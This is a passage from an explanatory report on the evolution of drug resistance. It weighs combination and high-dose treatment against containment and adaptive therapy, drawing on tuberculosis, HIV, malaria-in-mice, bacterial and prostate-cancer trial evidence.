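A single mutation that makes a cell resistant to both drugs, among the 6.6 billion base pairs of its DNA, removes almost all of the benefit for most patients. Adding a third drug doesn't help if the same mutation defeats that one too. *Combination of Two but Not Three Current Targeted Drugs Can Improve Therapy* reached this conclusion for the drugs available in 2009 against chronic myeloid leukaemia. Even without such mutations, the figures depend on how often cells divide. If they divided every day instead of every week, Bozic and colleagues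 would expect two drugs to fail in 37 per cent of the patients.

The drugs also have to act at the same time. For a tumour of a billion cells and two drugs, with no single mutation conferring resistance to both, Bozic and colleagues calculate that giving the drugs together succeeds 99.9 per cent of the time, while waiting for the first to fail before starting the second never succeeds. By the time of relapse, a billion cells resist the first drug, and some of them will almost certainly resist the second.

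The same reasoning applies to containment with one drug. Resistant cells eventually make up the whole tolerated burden, and a billion of them are as likely as any other billion cells to include some that resist the next drug. A doctor who could have cured the patient with two drugs at the start may then be unable to.

### Tuberculosis and the curable cancers

Tuberculosis was the first large test of combination treatment. *Origins of Combination Therapy for Tuberculosis* (Kerantzas and Jacobs, 2017) describes how the share of resistant bacteria in one patient rose from one in 88,750 to one in 367 during five weeks on the antibiotic streptomycin. In trials by the UK's Medical Research Council, 70 per cent of patients taking streptomycin alone had resistant infections after 120 days, compared with at most 9 per cent of those who also took a second drug, para-aminosalicylic acid (PAS).

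Doctors then added isoniazid, and they considered this three-drug combination the first cure, with relapse rates as low as 4 per cent among patients treated for one to two years. Kerantzas and Jacobs attribute much of its success to how rarely a bacterium resists all three drugs. If one bacterium in 100,000 resists each drug, only one in 10¹⁵ resists all three, and even a severe case involves only about 10⁸ to 10¹⁰ bacteria. Today's standard treatment uses four drugs over six months and typically cures 85 per cent of new cases that are susceptible to them, and at best 98 per cent.

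But even with two drugs, up to 9 per cent of patients developed streptomycin resistance, far more than the calculation would suggest. The most likely reason is that PAS was not killing all the bacteria that streptomycin missed. A second drug protects the first only if it is strong enough to kill the bacteria on its own. In a further trial, patients who took 5 grams of PAS a day did well clinically, but 41 per cent of them had streptomycin-resistant infections after five months, compared with 7 per cent of those taking 20 grams.

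Treatment must also reach every bacterium. Colijn and colleagues explain that patients may miss doses, receive poor-quality drugs or absorb them badly, and that some bacteria live in lung cavities where certain drugs penetrate poorly or work less well. These bacteria then face only one effective drug, even though the patient is taking several. According to *Insights into the processes that drive the evolution of drug resistance*, Gao and colleagues found that 62 of 1,671 infections initially susceptible to four drugs acquired some form of resistance during standard treatment.

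In the 1940s Sidney Farber gave children with leukaemia a single drug, aminopterin, and about 30 per cent went into remission. But *Secondary Resistant Mutations to Small Molecule Inhibitors in Cancer Cells* recounts that their cancers eventually became resistant and the children died. Farber was reluctant to raise the dose because his patients were already suffering, and Emil Frei and Emil Freireich proposed combining several drugs instead. Combination chemotherapy now cures most children with acute lymphoblastic leukaemia, the most common form. Combinations based on cisplatin cure most men with testicular cancer, even after it has spread.

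These cures show that doctors can remove a large population of evolving cells, but not that the same approach would work on most cancers. Leukaemia and testicular cancer are unusually sensitive to chemotherapy, and drugs reach cells in the blood more easily than cells deep in a solid tumour. Bozic and colleagues note that solid tumours become resistant to a targeted drug within a few months in most patients.

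### "Hit hard, hit early", from Ehrlich to Ho

The doctrine predates the mathematical arguments for it. *Evolutionary epidemiology models to predict the dynamics of antibiotic resistance* traces "hit hard, hit early" to Paul Ehrlich, the German scientist who developed the first effective drug for syphilis. His original purpose was to reduce the number of microbes quickly so that treatment would work better, not to prevent resistance. Fleming later gave similar advice about penicillin. One modern reason to use the highest tolerable dose is to limit new mutations. *Does High-Dose Antimicrobial Chemotherapy Prevent the Evolution of Resistance?* gives another, which is that a strong dose can also kill microbes that are only partly resistant.

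Cancer medicine borrowed the goal of leaving no survivors from the treatment of infections. *Cancer treatment innovators discover Charles Darwin* (Gatenby and Whelan, 2019) describes how the success of antibiotics encouraged researchers to look for similar "magic bullets" against tumours. In 1964 Skipper and colleagues proposed that a successful cancer treatment had to kill every cancer cell, just as an antibiotic had to kill every harmful bacterium. By then researchers knew that resistance could arise before exposure to the threat. *Therapy's Shadow*, a history of resistance to chemotherapy, credits this discovery to a 1943 experiment in which Luria and Delbrück showed that the mutations that made bacteria resistant to viruses arose before exposure to any virus.

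The early history of HIV treatment shows why treating early is not enough. *When to start antiretroviral treatment?* (Geffen and Low, 2017) describes the first controlled trial of the drug AZT, published in 1987. Over 24 weeks, one of the 145 patients with AIDS who took AZT died, compared with 19 of the 137 who took a placebo. But the virus soon became resistant. In the later Concorde trial, patients who started AZT before they had symptoms fared no better than those who waited. About a fifth of each group died or developed AIDS, and the early starters were more likely to have a resistant virus by the time they fell ill.

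David Ho, an American AIDS researcher, argued in 1995 for hitting HIV "early and hard". He had shown that the virus fights the immune system from the start of infection, with no dormant phase, and new drugs were making combination treatment practical. Time reported that HIV would need at least three mutations at once to resist a combination, and that Ho's collaborator Alan Perelson had estimated the odds against this at 10 million to one. Patients who take such a combination reliably now have a very small risk of resistance and a near-normal life expectancy.

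Doctors disagreed for another twenty years about whether to start treatment early. In 2000 Harrington and Carpenter replied that doctors should hit HIV hard only when necessary, because no treatment could eradicate it, the drugs had dangerous side effects, and missed doses could produce a virus resistant to several drugs. American guidelines based the decision on the number of CD4 immune cells in a microlitre of blood. The threshold for starting treatment fell from 500 in 1987 to 200 in 2003, then rose again. The START trial largely settled the question in 2015. Among nearly 4,700 patients, 42 of those who started immediately suffered a serious illness or died, compared with 96 of those who waited. The trial studied patients' health, so it provides little evidence on whether early treatment prevents resistance.

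Current treatment suppresses HIV without eradicating it. Copies of the virus survive in resting immune cells, and the infection usually returns if the patient stops taking the drugs. The virus can still go decades without becoming resistant, because it barely copies itself while suppressed and so produces very few mutants. This weakens the claim that any survivor keeps evolving, since survivors have to reproduce to evolve. But it doesn't support containing tumours, because a tolerated tumour is full of dividing cells.

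### Where a cure is possible

Most advocates of containment, including Hansen and colleagues, accept this argument when a cure is realistic. *Preventing evolutionary rescue in cancer using two-strike therapy* (Patil, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025), which Viossat and Noble co-wrote, looks for ways to eradicate tumours but suggests long-term control when resistant cells are abundant and relatively fit. The two positions are compatible because the theorems only compare how long treatments delay failure in a model where failure is inevitable.

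The choice is harder when a cure is possible but unlikely. In the capped simulation by Viossat and Noble, containment at the largest tolerable size delays the lethal burden by about ten months compared with the maximum tolerated dose. If a cure would give the patient another twenty years, aggressive treatment gives longer average survival whenever its chance of success is above about 4 per cent. If a cure would give ten years, the threshold is about 10 per cent. This ignores side effects, and a patient might reasonably prefer ten more months that are fairly certain to a small chance of decades. Still, a cure is worth so much more than a delay that containment makes sense only when doctors are confident that a cure is very unlikely. They often can't be sure, because tests can miss small numbers of resistant cells.

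Treatment may not have to kill every tumour cell itself. Mokari and Morsky (2026), in *Strategies for tumor elimination and control under immune evasion and chemotherapy resistance*, describe the choice between eradication and containment as "fight to win" or "fight to not lose", and model a tumour attacked by both chemotherapy and the immune system. If immune cells are numerous enough to kill every type of tumour cell faster than it can multiply, a small remnant dies out. But chemotherapy also kills immune cells, so a higher dose can let a resistant remnant survive.

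When patients can't tolerate two treatments together, doctors can give them in turn, and some researchers propose starting the second before the first has failed. Gatenby and colleagues argued in 2020 for switching while the tumour is still shrinking. They assumed that very small tumours cannot sustain themselves, so a modest second strike could shrink the tumour enough for it to die out. Patil and colleagues dropped this assumption and found that the best time to switch is when the tumour is close to its smallest size. Switching slightly late is usually better than switching too early, because the first drug has longer to kill cells that the second would miss. With their standard parameters, the chance of eradication reached 95 per cent only if the tumour had no more than about seven million cells when treatment began, and it never exceeded 40 per cent above a hundred million cells. Bozic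 and colleagues put the smallest tumour that a scan can detect at about 63 million cells, so the tumours with the best prospects would be too small to detect. The real limit may be higher, since Patil and colleagues deliberately assumed a large number of resistant cells at the start. In Healthcare in Europe's *How to improve cancer cure rates?* (February 2026), Noble says he has reason to hope that three or more treatments could eliminate larger tumours. Three small trials of the approach are under way, in prostate cancer, breast cancer and rhabdomyosarcoma, a cancer of soft tissue.

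## Whether hard treatment speeds or slows resistance in infections

A higher dose of an antibiotic reduces the supply of new resistant mutants, which is the argument for eradication. But it also kills more of the sensitive microbes that compete with resistant ones, an effect called competitive release, which is the argument for containment. Infections are well suited to comparing the two effects because researchers can put known numbers of sensitive and resistant microbes into a mouse or a glass vial and then vary the drug.

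### Two effects in one formula

Troy Day and Andrew Read combined both effects in *Does High-Dose Antimicrobial Chemotherapy Prevent the Evolution of Resistance?* (2016). They count resistance as having emerged only when resistant microbes become numerous enough to cause symptoms or spread to someone else. A resistant microbe must first be present, and its descendants must then avoid dying out by chance while there are still few of them. For a dose c, the probability that resistance emerges is approximately

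1 − exp(−[D(c) + S(c)])

D is the risk from mutants that arise during treatment. Day and Read multiply λ, the rate at which sensitive microbes produce resistant mutants, by π, the chance that a mutant's lineage survives, and add up the result over the whole course. S is the risk from n resistant microbes that were there at the start. Each lineage dies out with probability 1 − π, so all of them die out with probability (1 − π)ⁿ, and S is minus the logarithm of that:

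S = −n ln(1 − π)

A higher dose lowers λ, the rate at which resistant mutants arise, but raises π, the chance that a resistant strain takes hold, through competitive release. In an infection, killing sensitive microbes can help resistant ones by weakening the immune response as well as by leaving them more food. Mutation supply affects only D, the risk from mutants that arise during treatment. A higher dose can therefore only increase S, the risk from resistant microbes already present, unless it is high enough to act on those microbes themselves.

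Invented figures can illustrate how easily the better choice between a low and a high dose can change. Suppose a low dose lets five resistant mutants arise during treatment, each with a 2 per cent chance of founding a lasting lineage, while a high dose lets only 0.2 arise on average, each with a 30 per cent chance.

| Resistant microbes at the start | Chance of resistance, low dose | Chance of resistance, high dose |
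|---|---|---|
| None | 9.5% | 5.8% |
| Three | 15% | 68% |

The high dose is better than the low dose for a patient who starts with no resistant microbes. If the patient starts with three, far too few for any test to find, the high dose is more than four times as risky as the low dose.

### Why the best dose lies at one end of the range

Without a drug, resistance rarely emerges, because the sensitive majority suppresses the resistant microbes. At a very high dose it can't emerge either, because the drug stops even the resistant type. So the risk must peak somewhere in between. *The path of least resistance* (Kouyos, Metcalf and colleagues, 2014) draws a curve of the same shape for how fast resistance evolves.

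Doctors can use only the part of that curve between the lowest dose that still cures the patient and the highest dose the patient can tolerate. If the curve rises to a single peak and then falls, the risk is always lowest at one of those two limits. Day and Read therefore recommend either the smallest effective dose or the largest tolerable one, and never a dose in between. They have not proved that the curve has only one peak, but they report that their models never produced any other shape and that experiments consistently find a single peak. In practice, doctors tend to give more than the minimum to avoid treatment failure and less than the maximum to avoid poisoning the patient, which speeds up resistance if the peak lies between the two limits.

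Day and Read simulated an acute infection that the immune system can eventually clear, and ran the simulation 5,000 times at each dose. In one version, the drug halved the growth of the sensitive strain at a concentration of 0.3 and that of the resistant strain at 0.45, in arbitrary units. The highest tolerable dose was best in this version because it also held back the resistant strain. In a second version, they changed only the resistant strain's figure, to 0.6. The highest tolerable dose then had little effect on the resistant strain, and the smallest effective dose was best. The high dose led to fewer outbreaks of resistant microbes than the low dose, but they were very large, while most of the low-dose outbreaks were too small to matter to the patient.

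This also explains an apparent contradiction with Ankomah and Levin, whose model favoured high doses. They counted resistance as having emerged as soon as one resistant microbe appeared. By that measure, the high dose also does better in Day and Read's second version. Much of the theoretical dispute is therefore about whether treatment should aim to prevent a resistant mutant or a large population of its descendants. A patient notices only the large population, though it always begins with a mutant.

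### How many resistant microbes tip the balance

The 2017 analysis by Hansen, Woods and Read gives the tipping point as a number of microbes. Suppose that containment holds the infection at its largest acceptable size, P, that R of the microbes are resistant, that replication stops altogether when the population reaches K, and that a fraction ε of the sensitive microbes' offspring become resistant. At any moment the sensitive microbes, which number P − R, have two effects on the growth of the resistant population:

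- they slow it by crowding, by an amount rR(P − R)/K
- they add to it by mutation, by an amount εr(P − R)(1 − P/K)

Here r is the rate of replication without crowding, which in the simplest case is the same for both types. Setting the two amounts equal and cancelling what they share leaves

R = ε(K − P)

Hansen, Woods and Read call this number the balance threshold. Sensitive microbes do more good than harm only above it.

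The infection from the start of this report had a billion bacteria, a capacity of two billion and a thousand resistant members. If one in ten million offspring becomes resistant, the threshold is 100 resistant bacteria, so that infection is well above it. The same is probably true of most infections that contain any resistant microbes. By the reasoning of the last section, a population that grew from one cell to a billion at that mutation rate would already contain about 2,000 resistant cells on average, or fewer if resistance has a cost. With a drug to which resistance is extremely rare, such as D-cycloserine, the threshold falls below a single bacterium. The formula ignores chance, so it means little at that point, and the practical question becomes whether the patient has any resistant bacteria.

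An infection that starts below the threshold is harder to judge. Containment speeds up the growth of the resistant population at first and slows it once there are more than R resistant microbes, and either effect can outweigh the other. If the patient can't tolerate a burden as large as the threshold, the slowing never happens and containment always fails sooner than aggressive treatment. Hansen, Woods and Read stress that this can happen even where aggressive treatment is bound to fail, so a bad prognosis alone doesn't justify trying containment.

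When containment is better, the gain depends on crowding, as it did in the logistic model for tumours. In these calculations, containment can delay failure more than 2.5 times as long as aggressive treatment if the acceptable burden is 80 per cent of the size at which the infection would stop growing by itself. At 60 per cent, the figure is about 1.5.

### Malaria in mice

Silvie Huijben and colleagues tested lighter treatment in mice (*Aggressive Chemotherapy and the Selection of Drug Resistant Pathogens*, 2013). They infected the mice with two strains of a rodent malaria parasite, one sensitive to the drug pyrimethamine and one resistant. In the first experiment, each mouse received about ten resistant parasites and a million sensitive ones. In the second, each mouse received a million sensitive parasites and, five days later, about 25 resistant ones. By then the sensitive parasites had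 multiplied to around a billion, so the resistant parasites were nearly as rare as a new mutation would be.

Treatment began on the sixth day. Some mice received no drug. Light treatment was a single dose of 4 milligrams per kilogram of body weight, moderate treatment was a single dose of 8, and aggressive treatment was a daily dose of 8 for five days in the first experiment and seven in the second. Each group began with eight or ten mice, and five to ten per group remained in the analysis.

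In untreated mice, the resistant parasites barely reached detectable numbers. The more drug the mice received, the more often resistant parasites came back and the more numerous they became. Huijben and colleagues used the number of transmissible forms in the blood to estimate the chance that a mosquito would pick up resistant parasites. That chance was negligible after light treatment and rose 162-fold after aggressive treatment. The aggressively treated mice were also the most infectious overall, counting both strains. Untreated mice had the worst anaemia and weight loss, but light treatment protected mice at least as well as aggressive treatment. In the first experiment, the aggressively treated mice had a second bout of anaemia when the resistant parasites returned.

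This is strong evidence for competitive release, but it reveals little about mutation supply. Every mouse received resistant parasites, so the experiment couldn't test the main advantage of aggressive treatment, which is preventing such parasites from arising. The moderate and aggressive groups also received the same daily dose for different lengths of time, so comparing them tests the effect of duration rather than daily dose.

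Other experiments with the same parasite had similar results. de Roode, Culleton and colleagues (2004), in *Competitive release of drug resistance following drug treatment*, infected mice with both strains and let mosquitoes feed on them. Sensitive parasites suppressed the resistant ones in untreated mice, but after treatment the resistant parasites spread to mosquitoes as well as if they had never had competitors. According to *The impact of within-host ecology on the fitness of a drug-resistant parasite*, treatment could expand the resistant population up to 500-fold, and the effect lasted long after the drug had gone, probably because the resistant parasites were by then the majority and suppressed the sensitive ones.

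The evidence for competition in people is less direct. *Within-host competition can delay evolution of drug resistance in malaria* cites surveys from across Africa, in which children had fewer parasites resistant to the drug chloroquine if they also carried sensitive ones. Other differences between the children could also explain this pattern.

### Starving the resistant parasites

The trade-off may be avoidable if something other than the dose can strengthen competition. Malaria parasites use a nutrient called pABA to make DNA. *A nutrient mediates intraspecific competition between rodent malaria parasites in vivo* reports that pyrimethamine-resistant parasites of several species need more pABA than sensitive ones. Giving mice extra pABA helped the resistant strain grow, up to a point, but made no difference to the sensitive strain.

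Wale, Sim and colleagues (2017), in *Resource limitation prevents the emergence of drug resistance by intensifying within-host competition*, combined drug treatment with a shortage of the nutrient pABA in mice. Among mice carrying both drug-sensitive and drug-resistant parasites, resistant parasites emerged in all those with plenty of pABA and in none of those deprived of it. The effect depended on competition between the strains, since resistant parasites emerged in almost all the deprived mice that had no sensitive parasites.

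The method worked whether the resistant parasites arose by mutation or the researchers introduced them, and it worked even when they were common. In a test that Milius described for Science News, Wale gave each mouse 100,000 resistant parasites along with a million sensitive ones. Competition and hunger had presumably reduced the resistant strain before the drug removed its competitors, so the dose could be high without leaving many resistant parasites free to multiply. The method therefore eradicates an infection by using the same competition that containment depends on. But it needs a resource that resistant microbes require more than sensitive ones, and researchers would have to find one for each pathogen and drug.

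### Bacteria at a set density

Hansen, Karslake and colleagues (2020), in *Antibiotics can be used to contain drug-resistant bacteria*, tested containment itself rather than a lighter dose. They grew *E. coli* in stirred vials while a computer measured bacterial density and added the antibiotic doxycycline whenever the density exceeded a set limit. One vial contained sensitive and resistant bacteria, and another contained the same number of resistant bacteria alone. Both received the same drug at the same times, so any difference between them came from the sensitive bacteria.

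When the limit was an optical density of 0.2 and resistant bacteria started as a tenth of the mixture, resistant bacteria alone passed the limit in six to nine hours. In all but one run, the mixture stayed below it for the whole experiment, which lasted about 22 hours on average. When the researchers halved the limit but kept the number of resistant bacteria the same, both populations passed it after similar times. The vials had a carrying capacity between 0.3 and 0.4, so the higher limit was at least half of capacity and the lower one at most a third.

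The equipment probably enlarged the effect, because fresh medium flowed through the vials and washed bacteria out at a steady rate. When crowding slows replication to little more than the washout rate, the population hardly grows. An immune system that removes microbes steadily would help containment in the same way, but the drug's effect in a patient could be quite different. Hansen and colleagues don't claim to have designed a clinical treatment.

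Sensitive bacteria also never made matters worse in the experiments. The researchers expected this, because at ordinary mutation rates their system could not reliably produce such a case in a day. By the end, the mixed vials contained mostly resistant bacteria, so containment had only delayed their takeover.

### The evidence for high doses

Most experiments on bacteria support high doses. Kouyos and colleagues reviewed studies in laboratory cultures and animals and found that high doses usually prevented new resistance from evolving in a broad range of species. The usual explanation is that high doses exceed the mutant prevention concentration, the lowest drug concentration that stops the least sensitive mutant a single mutation can produce. Above it, a bacterium would need two mutations at once to grow. The review found that doctors can often reach this concentration in the body.

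Evidence from patients with HIV also fits a curve in which the risk of resistance peaks at intermediate drug exposure. Treatment that doesn't completely stop the virus from copying itself makes new resistance more likely, and there is some evidence that the risk is greatest in patients who take an intermediate share of their pills.

High doses should work best when full resistance takes many small mutations, since a tolerable dose can then kill each partly resistant mutant before it acquires the next mutation. They should work less well when resistance arrives in one step, as when a bacterium takes up a complete resistance gene. In that case, dosing at the mutant prevention concentration offers little protection. Day and Read add that, for most individual tuberculosis drugs, this concentration is higher than patients can tolerate.

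Day and Read, however, list a number of experiments in which low doses did better. In rats with pneumonia, a lower dose cured the lung infection as well as aggressive treatment did and selected less strongly for resistance among gut bacteria. In crop experiments, low doses of fungicide best prevented resistant fungi from spreading.

The two bodies of evidence conflict less than they seem to, because each side has largely tested the situation in which its own theory predicts success. Kouyos and colleagues point out that most studies begin with a purely sensitive strain and watch for new mutants, which tends to favour aggressive treatment. The mouse and vial experiments that favour lighter treatment mostly began with resistant microbes already present, which removes the main argument for aggressive treatment. The review also calls the evidence surprisingly limited, and its many contributors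 came from both sides, including Read, Day and Huijben as well as Ankomah.

### What shorter antibiotic courses show

Doctors have traditionally told patients to finish their antibiotics even after they feel better, partly because surviving bacteria might become resistant. Randomised trials have weakened the case for that advice. According to Day and Read, short courses work as well as long ones in many cases, and some studies found that short courses reduce the risk of resistance.

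These trials show that the last days of a long course were unnecessary for the infections they covered. Stopping sooner makes sense because every extra day also exposes the patient's other bacteria to the drug. Harmless gut bacteria can become resistant and later pass their resistance genes to dangerous ones.

But shortening a course is different from lowering the dose. A patient who takes the full daily dose for five days instead of ten may have cleared the infection by the fifth day, in which case both courses eradicated it and the trial did not test the effect of leaving sensitive bacteria alive. Kouyos and colleagues consider it unclear whether doctors can safely stop the drug before it has cleared the infection and rely on the immune system to kill the remaining bacteria. A lower rate of resistance in the short-course group could also come entirely from bacteria in the gut. And the results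 do not carry over to every disease. In tuberculosis, long treatment mainly prevents relapse, and the evidence on whether a shorter course increases resistance is mixed. Day and Read propose comparable trials of the lowest effective dose, which would test their theory much more directly.

### What would settle it for a given pathogen

The right treatment depends first on which dose stops the resistant type. If patients can tolerate that dose and it reaches the whole infection, as with modern combination treatment for HIV, a high dose is the right choice and the other measurements hardly matter. If no tolerable dose stops the resistant type, whether to use a high dose depends on how many patients already carry that type and how strongly sensitive microbes suppress it.

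Doctors usually can't tell whether a particular patient has resistant microbes, but they may be able to estimate how common such patients are. In the invented example above, the low dose becomes the better policy once about one in 15 patients starts treatment with three resistant microbes. That share would be higher if competition were weaker, because killing the sensitive microbes would then do less to help the resistant ones grow. *How competition governs whether moderate or aggressive treatment minimizes antibiotic resistance* treats the strength of competition as the deciding factor. Researchers can measure it as Huijben's and Wale's groups did, by growing the resistant type with and without the sensitive one, but it is much harder to measure in people.

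Day and Read argue that if the best dose is always at one end of the usable range, a trial needs to compare only the two ends, which doctors generally know from ordinary practice. Such a trial would have to count resistant infections that grew large or spread, as well as new mutants, and include the usual proportion of patients who arrive with resistant microbes.

Kouyos and colleagues expect high doses to work best when a drug is new, because the first mutants are only partly resistant and a tolerable dose still kills them. As stronger resistance spreads, the balance shifts towards moderate treatment. In Estonia and Cuba, more than 90 per cent of patients with drug-resistant tuberculosis caught a strain that was already resistant, according to *Aggressive Chemotherapy and the Selection of Drug Resistant Pathogens*. For them, a dose chosen to prevent new mutations comes too late. Day and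 Read warn that when conditions change in this way, the best dose could drop abruptly from the highest tolerable dose to the lowest effective one.

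## What trials of adaptive therapy in cancer have found

Researchers have tested cancer containment mainly in patients with prostate cancer, which is unusually easy to monitor. Prostate cells release a protein called prostate-specific antigen (PSA) into the blood, so doctors can estimate a tumour's size from a monthly blood test between scans. Several prostate cancer drugs are also tablets, which patients can stop and restart.

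### The Moffitt trial

The first trial of adaptive therapy took place at the Moffitt Cancer Center in Florida, where Gatenby works. The patients had metastatic castration-resistant prostate cancer, which has spread and keeps growing after treatment has cut testosterone to very low levels. Some of the cancer cells make their own testosterone, and others use what their neighbours make. The drug abiraterone works against both by blocking an enzyme that cells need to make testosterone, but cells that can grow without testosterone are resistant to it.

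*Evolution-based mathematical models significantly prolong response to abiraterone* (Zhang, Cunningham and colleagues, 2022) compared 17 men who took abiraterone intermittently with 16 men at the same hospital who had responded equally well but took the drug continuously. Only men whose PSA had already halved on abiraterone could join the intermittent group. Each man in that group took the drug every day until his PSA fell below half its starting value, then stopped until it returned to its starting value. He repeated this cycle until the cancer grew despite the drug.

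| | Adaptive therapy (17 men) | Continuous treatment (16 men) |
|---|---|---|
| Median time to progression | 33.5 months | 14.3 months |
| Median overall survival | 58.5 months | 31.3 months |
| Alive at the time of the report | 7 | 0 |
| Still in the trial without progression | 4 | 0 |
| Average share of time without abiraterone | 46% | 0% |

The men on adaptive therapy had an estimated 41 per cent of the other group's risk of dying at any given time (95 per cent confidence interval 20 to 83 per cent). Zhang and colleagues report a p-value below 0.001 for survival, but that interval corresponds to a p-value of about 0.01. That would still be good evidence from so few patients if the two groups were comparable.

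Time to progression may not measure quite the same thing in the two groups. If a scan showed growth while a man was off abiraterone, he went back on it and stayed in the trial as long as the drug still worked. Men on continuous treatment were already taking the drug, so they could not restart it. The rule makes sense if the aim is to find out when abiraterone stops working, but it favours the adaptive group on this measure, though it can't explain the difference in survival.

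### The dispute over the control group

Zhang and colleagues found the 16 controls by searching the hospital's records for men who met the entry requirements but had chosen standard dosing. Men who choose standard dosing may differ from those who accept treatment breaks, for example because they or their doctors were more worried about the cancer. The men on adaptive therapy also had more frequent PSA tests, and closer attention could have helped them in other ways.

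In an interim report, *Integrating evolutionary dynamics into treatment of metastatic castrate-resistant prostate cancer*, Zhang, Cunningham and colleagues (2017) reported that the median time to progression for 11 men would be at least 27 months on 47 per cent of the standard dose. They concluded that this was a significant improvement over both the 16 controls and the 546 men who took abiraterone in an earlier phase 3 trial.

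In *On the reporting and analysis of a cancer evolutionary adaptive dosing trial*, Mistry (2021) objected to both comparisons. The interim report omitted the controls' lactate dehydrogenase, alkaline phosphatase and haemoglobin, three blood measurements that help predict how men on abiraterone will fare. The 546 men had entered the phase 3 trial before taking any abiraterone, so they included men who would never respond to it, while the Moffitt trial accepted only responders. Mistry concluded that there was still no evidence that adaptive dosing was better, and that patients should stay on continuous dosing until a well-run randomised trial had tested the adaptive approach.

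Zhang, Cunningham and colleagues (2021), in *Response to Mistry*, called Mistry's questions legitimate and both comparison groups "imperfect controls". They argued that the 16 controls were a reasonable match because all had responded to abiraterone. They also published data on each patient. The average Gleason score, a grade of how abnormal the cancer looks under a microscope, was 7.85 in the controls and 7.94 in the adaptive group, and average PSA before treatment was 36.5 and 29.7. The cancer had spread to similar places in both groups. Haemoglobin was above 10 in both, but the hospital had not routinely measured lactate dehydrogenase in the controls.

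The reply answers only part of Mistry's objection. Neither PSA nor Gleason scores differed significantly between the groups, but with 33 patients a test can easily miss a difference large enough to matter. Adjustment also cannot correct for unmeasured differences.

The controls may also have done unusually badly. Their median time to progression was 14.3 months, compared with 16.5 months in the phase 3 trial, even though that trial's group included men who did not respond. The Moffitt entry rules did admit some men in poorer health, and Zhang and colleagues cite a more recent study of routine care that found a median of 13.0 months. The adaptive group's time was still twice the phase 3 figure, so an unlucky control group could explain only part of the gap. Selecting men who respond well could explain some of the rest.

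The Moffitt group had planned a randomised trial to confirm its results, but by then doctors were giving abiraterone before the cancer became castration-resistant, so the group turned to that earlier stage instead.

### Whether competition explains the long survivors

Four men in the adaptive group were still cycling on and off abiraterone after 53 to 70 months. To find out why, Zhang and colleagues fitted the two-type competition model to each patient's PSA record. They estimated that one sensitive cell hinders a resistant cell about as much as six resistant cells do, up from the two they had assumed before the trial.

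At a value of six, resistant cells should decline whenever sensitive cells fill more than a sixth of the carrying capacity. In the simulations, three or four well-timed cycles brought the resistant population close to zero, and control could in theory last indefinitely. According to the simulations, the other men's cancers progressed because of overtreatment, while restarting the drug late did little harm. The protocol required scans to confirm each response, but these were done only about every three months. Some men therefore kept taking abiraterone for weeks or months after their PSA had halved. By the time they stopped, their PSA was below a tenth of its starting value and too few sensitive cells remained to suppress the resistant ones.

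This explanation is plausible, but nobody counted resistant cells in these men. A PSA test measures only total PSA, and the model divides that total between two cell populations by assuming that both release similar amounts of PSA and compete the same way in every patient. West and colleagues note that several quite different models fit PSA records about equally well. The four men may simply have started with fewer resistant cells. In both groups, patients with a smaller estimated share of resistant cells went longer without progression.

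### Adaptive therapy at an earlier stage

In *A Phase 1b Adaptive Androgen Deprivation Therapy Trial*, Zhang, Gallaher and colleagues (2022) treated men whose metastatic prostate cancer still responded to testosterone suppression. The men first took a testosterone-lowering drug and a newer hormone drug such as abiraterone for up to 16 weeks. Those whose PSA fell by more than 75 per cent then stopped both. When a man's cancer progressed, the doctors used his testosterone level to choose which drugs to restart, and stopped them again once his PSA had halved.

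By August 2022, scans had shown progression during treatment in two of the 16 men, both 28 months after their first dose. PSA had risen during treatment in those two and in two others. Eight men had needed treatment for less than 40 per cent of the time, and two had gone more than a year without drugs during their first break. Fewer than half the men had progressed at a median follow-up of 26 months, so the researchers could not yet calculate a median time to progression.

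These results show that the schedule is workable, but without a comparison group they can't show that it delays resistance. It also means little that none of the 16 men had progressed on scans by twelve months, because the researchers counted a man as evaluable only after at least that long on treatment under the protocol.

More recent evidence also suggests that long breaks are practical at this stage. CancerNetwork's *ADT/ARPI Suspension Displays Feasibility in Responders With Metastatic HSPC* (2026) describes the A-DREAM trial, in which 78 men who had responded well to similar drugs stopped taking them. After 18 months, 45 of them were still off treatment. That gave them a long time without side effects, but it doesn't show whether their cancers will take longer to become resistant.

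### Mice with and without the benefit

Experiments on mice can include a proper control group, and several have favoured adaptive therapy. In an early one, described in *Epithelial Ovarian Cancer and the Immune System*, researchers gave mice with human ovarian tumours progressively less of the drug carboplatin as the tumours responded. These mice survived to the end of the experiment with much smaller tumours than mice on standard doses. *Testing Adaptive Therapy Protocols Using Gemcitabine and Capecitabine* reports a similar result for a breast cancer that no longer responded to hormone treatment. Mice that received more drug died sooner, and their tumours became more resistant.

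In *Adaptive Therapy Exploits Fitness Deficits in Chemotherapy-Resistant Ovarian Cancer*, Hockings, Lakatos and colleagues (2025) found that mice lived longer on adaptive carboplatin than on standard treatment, even though the average daily dose was the same. The matched dose largely rules out the possibility that the mice lived longer simply because they received less of a toxic drug. In the laboratory, resistant ovarian cancer cells grew more slowly and died more often when they had to compete with sensitive cells for scarce resources. These results are some of the best evidence that competition from sensitive cells holds back resistant ones, because they combine a survival benefit with direct observation of that competition.

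Gatenby's own centre then found a cancer in which adaptive therapy did much worse than continuous treatment. Pressley, Cunningham and colleagues (2026), in *Density dependence and evolvability limit adaptive therapy in non-small cell lung cancer*, implanted human lung cancer cells in mice and gave one group the drug alectinib every weekday. In the adaptive group, they stopped the drug when a tumour had shrunk by at least a quarter and resumed it once the tumour had regained half of what it had lost. Mice survived for an average of 221 days on continuous treatment, 127 days on adaptive therapy and 52 days without treatment. Each group had only five mice, but the difference was statistically significant.

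Pressley and colleagues found no sign that crowding slowed tumour growth. In four of the five untreated mice, a model with a constant growth rate per cell fitted better than one with a carrying capacity. Sensitive cells could therefore do little to hold back resistant ones, and pauses in treatment mostly gave the tumour time to grow. The experiment supports Viossat and Noble's theoretical prediction that containment will do badly under these conditions. It also counts against using adaptive therapy in every case where a cure is out of reach.

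Resistance may also have worked differently in these tumours. Pressley and colleagues modelled it as a trait that every cell can increase or decrease. In their simulations, cells gained resistance under the drug faster than they lost it during a pause, and no adaptive schedule kept the tumour below its starting size for longer than continuous treatment did. Adaptive therapy often did better once cells lost resistance at least five times as fast as they gained it. But the models could not reproduce the rise and fall of tumours in the adaptive group, so this part of the explanation is less certain than the survival figures. The mice also lacked a working immune system, all the tumours came from a single cell line, and a patient's tumour could be more crowded.

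### Why fixed breaks are a different test

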